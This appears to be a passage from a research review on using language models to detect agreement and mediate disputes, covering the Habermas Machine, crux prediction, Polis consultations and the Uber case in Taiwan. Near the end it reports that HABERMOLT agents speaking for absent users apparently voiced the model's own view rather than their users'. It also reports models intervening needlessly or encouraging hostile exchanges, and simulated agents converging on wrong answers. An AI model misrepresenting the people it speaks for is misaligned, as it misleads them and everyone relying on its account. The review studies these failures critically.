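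The researchers made up the raters as well as the statements, so DELTA's success shows little more than that the calculation recovers the disagreements they built in. The failure of the direct ratings is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a model to tell whether two people mean the same thing. Exact-sounding language can easily hide a dispute. A rule that new commercial buildings must reach net-zero emissions on completion sounds strict, but people will disagree about whether a developer can comply by paying to plant trees abroad.

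### Vague statements did not win over opponents

Vague statements might attract support from both sides, since each side can read its own view into them. Dong and colleagues tested this using the simulated raters and records of real deliberations. Some of the records came from Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements and software groups the voters by how they vote. These covered one Taiwanese consultation about Uber and three Austrian ones about climate policy. For each statement, the researchers calculated a bridging score, the lower of the two main groups' rates of agreement. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other agreed, the score was 0.30.

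Vaguer statements did not get reliably higher bridging scores in any of the four consultations. In the energy consultation, they tended to get lower scores.

The other records came from an experiment with the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that writes joint statements for small groups. Dong and colleagues looked at 203 rounds of discussion in which at least one member initially favoured a proposal and at least one opposed it. People were less likely to "strongly agree" with the vaguer joint statements and more likely to agree slightly or stay neutral, while the share who disagreed changed little. So vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

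This evidence could easily miss a modest benefit from vagueness. Nobody checked the simulated raters against people on these texts. Suppose their scores again correlated at only 0.48 with human judgements of ambiguity, and their errors were unrelated to a statement's popularity. A true correlation of 0.30 between ambiguity and bridging would then appear as about 0.14 (0.48 × 0.30), which is hard to distinguish from zero in sets of 63 to 133 statements. The statements also differed in other ways, such as length, and the researchers had machine-translated those from Polis into English.

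The result also does not show that a vague question, such as whether AI should be safe, is a fair test of agreement. Polis participants were mostly voting on proposals for taxis, housing or energy, where a vague statement may look evasive. If the finding holds more widely, making a joint statement vaguer would do little to help a mediator get opponents to endorse it.

### Guessing a dispute's cruxes in advance

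When people really disagree, it helps to know their *crux*, a sub-question that the two sides answer differently and whose answer could change at least one side's conclusion. If a model could guess the crux before the two sides explained themselves, a mediator could ask about it directly.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict the factual questions behind their own disagreements. They had small language models forecast the winners of 59 college basketball games nine times each, and 15 events from the forecasting website Metaculus about 30 times each. Forecasts of the same event often relied on different assumptions. The researchers compared the forecasts in pairs, using a model to list the factual questions on which the two differed. They also had a model predict those questions without seeing any of the forecasts.

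For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that the forecasts would differ over whether free throws would be decisive. One actual difference was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

To compare the two lists, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 questions from each and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then calculated the share of groups containing questions from both lists. Many questions end up in a group of their own, so they needed a baseline. To get one, they shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from and calculated the share again.

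| Events | Groups with questions from both lists | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The below-baseline result shows that the predicted cruxes were of a different sort from the real ones. It doesn't mean that the model would have done better by guessing, because the shuffled baseline is the overlap to expect if both lists had been sampled from one pool of questions, and a list of irrelevant questions would also fall below it. Asking for more specific predictions hardly changed the overlap in the basketball data.

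Reading one finished forecast worked better than predicting the cruxes in advance. Questions from a single basketball forecast overlapped with the full list by 18.8%, compared with a baseline of 25.1%. On Metaculus, questions from a single forecast did about as well as the baseline, at 48.5% compared with 44.0%.

This evidence comes from models that disagree with themselves, not from people arguing with each other. The forecasting models were small, and the model that predicted the cruxes for Metaculus had not seen the web pages the forecasts relied on. Human arguments may be more predictable, because people often repeat their side's standard reasons, or they may be less predictable. For example, a model guessing what divides people over pausing AI might well suggest competition with China or the risk of extinction, but it would be wrong about A and B, who were arguing about a phone app.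 It therefore makes sense to ask both people for their reasons and compare the answers.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) scored cruxes by their effect on opinion about real events. Eight models were given 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, such as whether items stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. For each question, the models named a crux, a smaller question that the news would answer within 30 days. The score was how far the market's odds moved around the time of the answer, measured in bits, a unit of information. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits (equivalent to a move from 50% to about 57%). Movement at randomly chosen moments averaged 0.007 bits (50% to about 55%). The largest movement in each period, which can only be identified afterwards, averaged 0.129 bits (50% to about 71%).

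More capable models scored higher, so models released since then may do better. But wording causes part of the difficulty. On the Louvre question, one model asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether they would both arrest and charge one. The odds moved by 0.135 bits around the arrests but by only 0.002 bits around the charges four days later, because the market had already reacted. Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both contained a numerical threshold, 84% used different numbers, and 24% of those pairs had different answers. A small change in a question could likewise make two disputants seem to agree or disagree, so a mediator should try more than one wording before drawing a conclusion.

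### When asking works better than judging

In all of these studies except CruxBench, which did not test this, models did better when they put concrete questions or cases to the parties, or compared what the parties had said, than when they gave an opinion about a text or guessed in advance. Liu, Luo and colleagues found the same with teams of AI agents. On a test in which each agent held different information, questions from their trained model raised the teams' success rate from 24.6% to 35.4%. Telling the agents to look for hidden disagreements themselves added more than seven rounds of discussion per task but raised the rate only to 26.2%, so longer discussion does not explain the larger gain.

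The pattern has exceptions. The quality of the questions depends on the model that writes them. Qwen3-8B's questions scored 28.0, below the 32.2 that GPT-5.4 got by listing suspected disagreements. Asking a model directly can also work well if it already has both positions. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two personas with conflicting instructions. When asked whether the two were compatible, the models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of responses. When they were given an ordinary task instead, only 7% of responses stated that the personas were incompatible, and half did not mention any tension. So a model may be able to compare two disputants' positions without further questions if both have written them down precisely and someone asks for the comparison.

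In most of these tests, a language model also played the people who answered. That model's assumptions are written in its prompt, so it can consult them perfectly, while a real person may never have thought about the question. Real people answered only in the meetings and the campus-speech survey, and neither tested what the models can do in an argument. In the meetings, all three models wrote questions, so the study doesn't show how much better they did than a model that only read the transcript.

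Asking people what they meant also works only if they are still there to answer. Many online arguments end when one person stops replying, and a program that reads the thread a month later has only the transcript.

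## Experiments with AI mediators in small groups

An *AI mediator* is a language model that reads the views of several people and writes questions, summaries or joint statements they can respond to. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments on it with more than 5,700 adults in the United Kingdom.

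### How the Habermas Machine works

Up to five people consider a question about public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to one another directly. For each question, which takes about 15 minutes, the procedure runs like this:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
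3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, given what that person wrote.
4. The program counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
5. The people rate how strongly they agree with these statements and rank them. The same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the favourite.
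7. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the people rate and rank those.
8. Each person chooses between the best first statement and the best revised one.

Steps 3 and 4 simulate an election. Suppose the model predicts the following rankings for five people who are discussing the voting age:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it to 16 | Try 16 in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
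| Two | Keep it at 18 | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 |
| One | Try 16 in local elections | Keep it at 18 | Lower it to 16 |

Only one of the five people ranks the local trial first, but three prefer it to lowering the age everywhere, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, always picks the option that beats each of the others head to head, if there is one, so the trial wins. The winning statement can therefore be a proposal that hardly anybody had in mind at the start.

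Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. The researchers trained the writing model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model mainly on how earlier participants had ranked statements. The machine thus learned what people endorse, but it wasn't trained to describe what they already believed.

### The 2024 results

The researchers collected the data in 2023, in several separate experiments.

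| Experiment | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | The machine's statement and one by a human mediator | People preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Main experiments | 1,692 in 349 groups | Views before and after mediation | Group agreement rose by about 8 points |
| Critiques withheld | 245 in 50 groups | Revisions written with and without the critiques | People preferred those written with them |
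| No mediator | 372 in 75 groups | Views before and after rating one another's opinions | Group agreement did not change |
| Citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK | Views before and after mediation | Group agreement rose |

The human mediators were amateurs. The researchers picked one member of each group at random, gave that person some training and promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part, judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summed up the group's opinions, the quality that matters most for detecting agreement.

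*Group agreement* is the gap between the share of a group that agrees with a position, such as "taxes are too high", and the share that disagrees. If 80% agree and 20% disagree, group agreement is 60 points. In one of the three main experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Taking the same side is a looser standard than giving the same answer to a precise question, since two people who both think taxes are too high may want to cut different ones.

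In groups without a mediator, members read and rated one another's opinions, but their agreement hardly moved (−0.5 points), so exposure to other views was not enough to explain the rise. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers recruited these groups separately and did not ask them for critiques. The effect may not depend on AI, since views converged to a similar degree in the rounds that the human mediator won.

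To see how the machine treated minorities, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. For each question, they placed every opinion and group statement on a line from "no, I disagree" to "yes, I agree", then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. So the critiques moved the statements toward the minority. This measure is rough, because people's places on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in their own ratings of the position. It also doesn't show whether a statement includes the minority's reasons.

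People's own views still tended to move toward the majority. Of the rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

In the citizens' assembly, every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. All the groups used the AI mediator, so some of the change may have come just from spending time on the questions.

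### What an endorsement can mean

When all the members of a group endorse a statement, they may have agreed all along, the statement may have changed some of their minds, or they may accept it without fully believing it. The AI mediator has found a false disagreement only in the first case.

Suppose A and B, who have been quarrelling about whether to pause AI development, go through the procedure. A starts by agreeing that "AI development should be paused" and B by disagreeing. The machine proposes that the largest training runs should need a licence and that existing products should stay on sale, and both endorse this. B's endorsement could have come about in three ways:

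| What happened to B | Endorses the statement | Rating of "AI development should be paused" | Answer on licences, if asked privately beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always favoured licences and now sees what A meant | Yes | May rise | In favour |
| The statement persuaded B | Yes | May rise | Against or unsure |
| B still opposes licences but accepts a compromise | Yes | Probably stays the same | Against |

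The experiments recorded endorsements and before-and-after ratings (the second and third columns). These data can show that people endorsed a statement and that their ratings moved further than those of people who only read one another's opinions. They can't distinguish the first row from the second, because a rating can rise either when someone is persuaded or when someone finally understands what the words mean. Distinguishing the two would require the data in the fourth column, which the researchers did not collect.

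When people rated the first statements, they had not yet read anyone else's opinion, so any agreement at that stage did not come from a debate and may have existed already. But the statements themselves could have persuaded them. Each statement was also a paragraph containing several claims, so a person who endorsed the whole may have cared about only one of them.

In the survey after each round, people said their view had not changed in 60.3% of cases. In 66.6% of cases, they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. The same person must therefore have given both answers in at least about 27% of cases (60.3 + 66.6 − 100). In those cases, the machine apparently put into words something the person believed they already thought. A false disagreement would look like two people on opposite sides both answering this way, but the averages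 don't show how often that happened. People may also fail to notice that their view has shifted.

A better test would use two sets of groups. Researchers could run the machine with the first set, break each winning statement into precise yes-or-no questions, and ask the second set those questions privately before showing them the statement. If opponents in the second set gave matching answers, they already agreed before reading the statement. If they gave different answers and then endorsed the statement, they had either been persuaded by it or come to accept it.

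### Work since 2024

Chinchilla dates from 2022, so the 2024 results are weak evidence of what current models could do. But a larger model may not help by itself. When the researchers replaced their small trained predictor with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much newer model that they had not trained for the task, Gemini did worse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a review by the machine's designers, attributes the small predictor's advantage to its training on real people's rankings. It also reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

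The review contains no new experiment, but it describes weaknesses that would matter in an actual dispute. The predictor may be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, which would make their votes in the simulated election wrong. The designers suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking a clarifying question when the predictor is unsure. The machine also depends on people being sincere. Someone who exaggerated an opinion might pull the joint statement toward their side, but nobody has measured how well this works.

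The designers also worry that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues found little sign that vaguer statements win over opponents, but they did not study a system designed to win endorsement from a thousand people at once.

In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer talked to 90 people in the United States about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire locals before foreigners. GPT-4.1 read each transcript and predicted whether the person supported two specific policies. It correctly predicted 82% of the votes that people had cast before the interview. If its errors were independent, it would be right about both people in 67% of pairs, even after reading an interview with each of them on the subject.

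Agora uses these predictions to train people to write compromises. In an experiment, 44 students drafted policies and watched the predicted support change. Students who could also hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their reasons reported understanding other perspectives better, and their drafts acknowledged more viewpoints. The interviewees did not vote on the drafts, so the experiment did not measure their actual support.

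### The objection to aiming at consensus

In April 2025, Habermas publicly distanced himself from the machine. He said the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

*Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe, 2025) questions what kind of agreement a program that generates consensus can produce. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe argues that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the kind of discussion that ought to guide deliberation, and never said deliberation should be organised around reaching it. On this view, people who exchange reasons may deliberate well even if they remain divided, and settling on an agreeable paragraph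 may involve no deliberation at all.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design gives humans a secondary role, since they supply opinions and votes while the machine combines them. *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, an essay in Noema, argues that the evaluation assumes democracy aims at consensus, because the designers built a system to bring people together and then treated their coming together as a sign of success.

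The designers anticipated part of this in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view. People may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they think the process was fair. In the 2026 review, they define *common ground* as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A statement could say that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, and people remain free to reject whatever the machine proposes.

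This fairly answers the charge that the machine must hide disagreement. It answers the essay in Noema less well, because the designers trained the machine on endorsement, and two of their main results are that people preferred its statements and moved closer together. It also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to use the machine to detect agreement, because if people can endorse a statement they don't believe, their endorsement is poor evidence that they agree.

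Zaghouani proposes changes that would make an AI mediator's statements more informative. Every statement would have to name the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Software would trace each clause to the contributions behind it, partly by removing a contribution and checking whether the clause changes when the model rewrites it. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, with a basic limit of three challenges per round. Someone who accepted a clause after this process would have considered that specific claim, not just the whole paragraph. There are no results for this design yet.

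### Mediating flame wars

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) studies Reddit flame wars. Unlike participants in a DeepMind experiment, the people in these arguments had not agreed to an hour of polite discussion. Li and colleagues collected 1,834 posts on games, lifestyle, religion, social justice, sport and technology, and had Gemini 2.5 score how likely each was to contain a flame war. They extracted 737 threads from the high-scoring posts, each centered on the two users who fought the most.

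Twelve models then wrote a judgement of each thread, which identified unfair claims and points where the quarrel escalated, and a message meant to calm the users down. Three leading models proposed principles of good mediation for each thread, and three people checked and edited them. A small language model then scored each judgement and message out of 10 against the edited principles.

Average marks ranged from 7.81 for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, to 8.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 got 8.21, the same as Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Either mediation requires little ability or, more probably, the marking doesn't separate good work from mediocre work.

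The researchers also inserted some of the messages into the threads and had a small model write what the users might say next. The simulated users became less abusive and used fewer exclamation marks, but they were almost as argumentative as before. This would be a reasonable outcome for a mediator, since people who really disagree can do so politely. But no Reddit user read the messages, and nobody asked the users what they thought about the subject. The study therefore can't show whether any of the 737 flame wars was a false disagreement, or whether a model would have noticed.

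The researchers compared the models' messages with mediation messages that trained human annotators had written for an earlier collection. The models' messages were much longer and harder to read, and they contained fewer questions. In the work meetings that Liu, Luo and colleagues recorded, questions to the participants exposed hidden differences, so a mediator that asks fewer questions gives up its best source of evidence about whether people agree. Prompting the models to ask more questions might well fix this.

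### When models see something in nothing

A mediator in a comment thread also has to decide when to speak. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) compared people's decisions with models'. The researchers cut discussions from Wikipedia, Reddit, public consultations, radio and formal debates into excerpts, most of them six comments long. They trained ten people, all experienced in labelling language data, in facilitation tactics. These people read the excerpts and decided whether they would step in to encourage something, to discourage something, or not at all. Six openly downloadable models did the same. After the researchers removed garbled excerpts, 721 remained.

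The people mostly chose not to intervene in the discussions, while the models often did. In 36 excerpts, none of the people chose the answer that most of the models gave. The table shows all the answers for these excerpts.

| Decision | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 52.3% | 5.4% |
| Discourage | 22.7% | 29.6% |
| Both | 19.4% | 3.7% |
| Do nothing | 5.6% | 61.3% |

Many of these excerpts contained little more than greetings, a "yes" or a "thank you", or a chairperson managing turns. Tsirmpas and colleagues describe the models as "overreading" them, as if every exchange needed a substantive label. Some models also missed hostility. In an argument about gender roles and childcare, one user answered another with a crude description of pregnancy. All ten people wanted to discourage this, but three of the six models chose to encourage the discussion, perhaps because the users were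 still exchanging arguments.

The percentages in the table describe only the most extreme disagreements, about 5% of the excerpts, so they don't show how the models usually behave. The models were also small or old by current standards (versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2), and the researchers shrank them further to run them on their own computers. Stronger models may be more restrained.

A "yes" in a thread may accept a claim, or it may only acknowledge that somebody has spoken. A model that finds meaning in a "yes" that ten people thought empty might also mistake it for agreement, which would be a problem for a mediator trying to find where people agree. The study did not test this, because its labels record whether to intervene, not what the speakers believe.

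A second test required programs to predict, from a comment and up to three before it, whether the real facilitator spoke next. Small classifiers that the researchers had trained on such data reached an F1 between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the collection. On the radio and television debates, one model without this training predicted an intervention after practically every comment. Its recall was 1.00, its precision 0.35 and its F1 0.52, slightly above the trained classifier's 0.50. Both kinds of program were thus poor at predicting when a person would step in, and the untrained model's F1 was misleading because the model barely distinguished between comments.

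### Simulated groups agree too easily

Several of these tests, including the flame-war study, used language models in place of people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) checked how well a group of these models reproduces a real group.

The human data came from small groups who discussed a card puzzle in an online chat. Players see several cards, each showing a letter or a number, and choose the ones they need to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The correct choice is every vowel and every odd number, but most people get it wrong at first. Each player answered alone, discussed the puzzle with the group and answered again.

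Shao replayed 100 of these groups with AI agents. Each agent took the place of one player and started from that player's first answer, without seeing the correct solution or what the human group had said. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before replying. A group counted as reaching full consensus if all its final answers were identical.

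In the 45 groups where every human member had posted at least one message, people reached full consensus 51.1% of the time. The agents replaying them did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

The restriction to 45 groups matters because about a fifth of the players never wrote anything, while the agents almost always did. A silent player's first answer stays on record and can prevent a unanimous result. Human consensus across all 100 groups is 24.0% if silent players count and 57.0% if they don't. Shao chose the 45 groups after seeing the results, which normally calls for caution, but a comparison based on the answers that players in 98 groups submitted gave nearly the same gaps, 34 points for chat mode and 44 for reasoning mode.

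The agents' agreement did not mean they had found the right answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the agents could not recall a famous puzzle, the reasoning agents still reached consensus in 98.7% of groups. In 74.0% of groups, they agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao also ran the original puzzle with the agents' messages hidden from one another. The chat agents agreed in only 31% of groups, compared with 87% when they could read the messages, so most of their agreement had come from swaying each other. The reasoning agents still agreed in 91% of groups. They were copies of one model solving the same puzzle, so they hardly needed a discussion to reach the same answer.

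These results don't measure how well a model detects agreement, because the agents acted as group members and no model read a human discussion to judge whether its members agreed. A program that compared the players' submitted answers would have detected every consensus. A model could be far too agreeable as a participant and still read other people's arguments accurately.

These simulated groups had no mediator, yet the great majority ended in unanimity. If a study had added a mediator and reported that 85% of the groups reached agreement, the mediator would have got the credit for something the agents do anyway. Tests with simulated people therefore need a comparison group without a mediator, and preferably some real people too. The Habermas Machine is less exposed to this problem because it uses simulated votes only to choose which statements to show, and real people then rate them.

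Simulated groups may err in different directions on different subjects. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, which has no correct answer, and the agents converged *less* than the students had. With only five groups and 20 students, this is weak evidence, but political arguments resemble the classroom discussion more than the card puzzle.

Detecting agreement becomes a practical problem when AI agents speak for real people. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe *HABERMOLT*, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, which it later uses to write opinions and rank joint statements. Users can then correct what their agents wrote.

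The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions that the agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745 (766 opinions), while those written after an interview on the specific topic scored 0.649 (only 33 opinions). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had substantial notes about their users. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar (0.747).

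Low and colleagues suspect that the agents' responses reflected the models' own view of a topic rather than the user's. If so, two agents could agree about AI regulation even though their users would have disagreed.

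## AI summaries and opinion maps in large public consultations

When thousands of people take part in a consultation, nobody can ask every pair of them what they meant. Organizers can instead look for agreement by comparing people's votes on one another's statements, as the open-source website Polis does, or by having a language model read what people wrote and identify the positions they share. People who vote for the same statement have expressed their agreement directly, but a model has to infer it and can make the mistakes found in tests of stance detection and argument mining. Many recent consultations combine both methods.

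### How Polis draws its map

The most detailed independent study of Polis is by Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, who collected the votes from 119 conversations on the site. A conversation works like this:

1. The organisers write some opening statements, typically about 23.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone.
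3. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then reduces each row to two numbers that capture as much as possible of how people's votes differ. These are the person's position on a map.
4. The software sorts people into groups by their distance from one another on the map.
5. It reports which statements divide the groups and which ones all of them support.

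Participants vote on statements, so no annotator or model has to guess their stance. Suppose A and B, the pair who quarrelled about pausing AI development, both voted for "the largest training runs should need a licence" and "existing AI products should stay on sale". Their votes would match, however angry their posts were. But this only works if somebody has submitted those two statements and both A and B have seen them.

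The software can only divide participants into two to five groups, so it cannot put everybody in one group, even if they agree about nearly everything. It reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure. Each calculation starts from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, he got the same number of groups in only 70 of 112 conversations. He does not argue that either count is correct.

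The software also decides which statements people see most. Its formula is

priority = [(1 − p) × (1 + E) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes a statement has received, *a* is (agree votes + 1) / (S + 2), *p* is (passes + 1) / (S + 2), and *E* is the statement's distance from the centre of the map. The last term favours new statements. After ten votes, a statement that everybody supported gets 121 times the priority of an equally distant one that everybody opposed, because *a* is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. A bug disabled the formula between March 2025 and July 2026, giving all statements an equal chance.

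Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. A long list of agreed statements is therefore normal for Polis and does not show that a particular public is unusually united. The organisers also filter what people can vote on, and they rejected nearly half of the statements that participants submitted. People had tended to pass on the rejected statements rather than oppose them.

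### A score for support across groups

A statement can win a majority just because one group is large. The bridging score that Dong, Thorburn and colleagues used corrects for this, because only the less favourable group counts:

bridging score = min(pA, pB)

Here *pA* and *pB* are the shares of groups A and B that agree. Suppose 80 people in group A and 20 in group B vote on two statements about the ride-hailing company Uber.

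| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber may carry on as it does now | 76 of 80 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 78% | 0.10 |
| Uber must insure its passengers | 60 of 80 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 74% | 0.70 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second has far more support across the divide. Polis uses a related measure, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes as picking out opinions that people both inside and outside any given group would probably approve of.

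Two people from opposing groups can still disagree about a high-scoring statement. If 75% of one group and 70% of the other agree with the insurance statement, and everyone else disagrees, then both people agree in 52.5% of cross-group pairs (0.75 × 0.70) and both disagree in 7.5% (0.25 × 0.30). The other 40% of pairs are divided, even though the statement scores 0.70.

The score also depends on how the software divides voters into groups. Suppose it splits group A into one group of 60, of whom 57 support compulsory insurance, and another of 20, of whom 3 do. Nobody has changed their vote, but the lowest rate of agreement is now 15%, so the score falls from 0.70 to 0.15. The score is even less stable when groups are small. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in December 2024 had 104 online voters and five groups.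 With an average of about 21 people per group, one vote changes a group's rate of agreement by nearly five percentage points.

### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known Polis consultation took place in Taiwan in the summer of 2015. It was part of vTaiwan, a process that volunteers and the government had set up after mass protests over how the government made decisions. The question was whether UberX, in which drivers carried passengers in private cars, had to follow the same laws as taxi companies. The organisers explained on the voting page, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, that they were looking for different groups and the opinions those groups shared, rather than counting how many people took each side.

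Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, re-examined the records, which cover 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. The software found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two from the third day onward. The tool's designers described the final two as for and against Uber, but Moats and Tseng found the boundary blurred. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked cheap fares and flexible work for drivers, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted compulsory insurance and compliance with local rules.

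So people whom the software had put on opposite sides supported some of the same statements, and an argument can hide this kind of agreement. Moats and Tseng may overstate the overlap, because their own map used only votes in favour. They also point out that votes are ambiguous, since someone might press "agree" to mean that a point is relevant.

One popular statement called on the government to make taxi companies match the quality of Uber's service. It had 95% support across the groups, according to a post by Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, which nishio reproduces in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*. But the statement didn't address whether Uber should be allowed to operate, so people could vote for it whether they wanted Uber banned or legalised.

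In its written response, Uber also reported a split in the votes. Among people who had used the service, 81% agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with 34% of those who hadn't, so the bridging score between the two groups was 0.34. Uber attributed the gap partly to misunderstanding among non-users. We can't tell from the votes whether that was right, because non-users may have understood the safety measures and thought them inadequate. A company has an interest in treating opposition as a mistake, and anyone who uses a program to look for false disagreements could be tempted to do the same.

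The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a public meeting that August, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Moats and Tseng report that the Ministry of Transportation then revised several regulations. But in December 2016, the legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed ride services to the highest in the world, according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). Uber suspended its service the following February.

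AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020) reports that Uber returned in 2017 by working with car-rental firms. In 2019, under pressure from the taxi industry and with an election approaching, the ministry barred rental firms from charging by the trip, and Uber joined the government's taxi programme at fares close to those of ordinary taxis. Tang describes the outcome more favourably, saying that Uber became a legal taxi company and that passengers and drivers helped to set the norms.

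Uber could have insured its passengers as a rental service, as a taxi company or under a new kind of licence. The two sides did agree on insurance, but that couldn't settle their dispute over what sort of business Uber should be.

### Adding a language model to the votes

In early 2025, Warren County in Kentucky asked residents what they wanted the Bowling Green area to be like in 2050. Residents voted on ideas on Polis. Then Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on the Gemini model, sorted the ideas by theme and wrote a report, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Darshana Narayanan, who managed the project locally, told the Bowling Green Daily News that reading thousands of lines of text had been one of the bottlenecks of Polis.

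Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, the public version of the report, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. Since there were 3,940 ideas, the average resident voted on about 131 of them, or 3%. If the software had chosen ideas at random, two average residents would have voted on only about four of the same ones (131² / 3,940). The votes could therefore identify ideas that many residents liked, but they were too sparse to show whether two particular neighbours agreed. Shorter lists would help, since Gelauff found that in conversations with few statements, the typical participant voted on 93% of them, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations.

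Residents' votes determined the level of support for each idea, which limited the damage Sensemaker could do. The model could still put an idea under the wrong theme or give a minor idea too much weight. Readers can also infer too much agreement from a correct summary. The head of the county government welcomed the more than 80% positive response to redeveloping the riverfront, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*. People who support redevelopment may still disagree about whether the riverfront should have flats or a park, and who should pay.

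He also told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting attracts 23 people, at least 20 of them unhappy. The website reached far more people, equivalent to about a tenth of the city's population. But they chose to take part, so a view held by 80% of them is not necessarily held by 80% of the county. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes the report, which has 12 topics and 70 subtopics, as one stage in the planning, alongside recommendations from groups of volunteers.

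Much of the evidence that Sensemaker worked comes from Google. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that the tool saved an average of 28 days of work, and that 83% of the residents surveyed thought the report would lead to a better plan. Neither figure measures whether the report described residents' views accurately. Gelauff's work independently checks Polis, but it doesn't cover Sensemaker's summaries.

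In California, the model had more to infer. According to The Democracy Column, the state had planned to launch its new platform, Engaged California, with a discussion of social-media rules for young people, but a few weeks before the launch it changed the topic to recovery from the January 2025 Los Angeles fires. More than 900 people affected by the fires wrote over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 policy options, producing an action plan, according to a 2026 Miami Herald opinion piece by Jeffery Marino and Micah Weinberg, who were involved in the programme.

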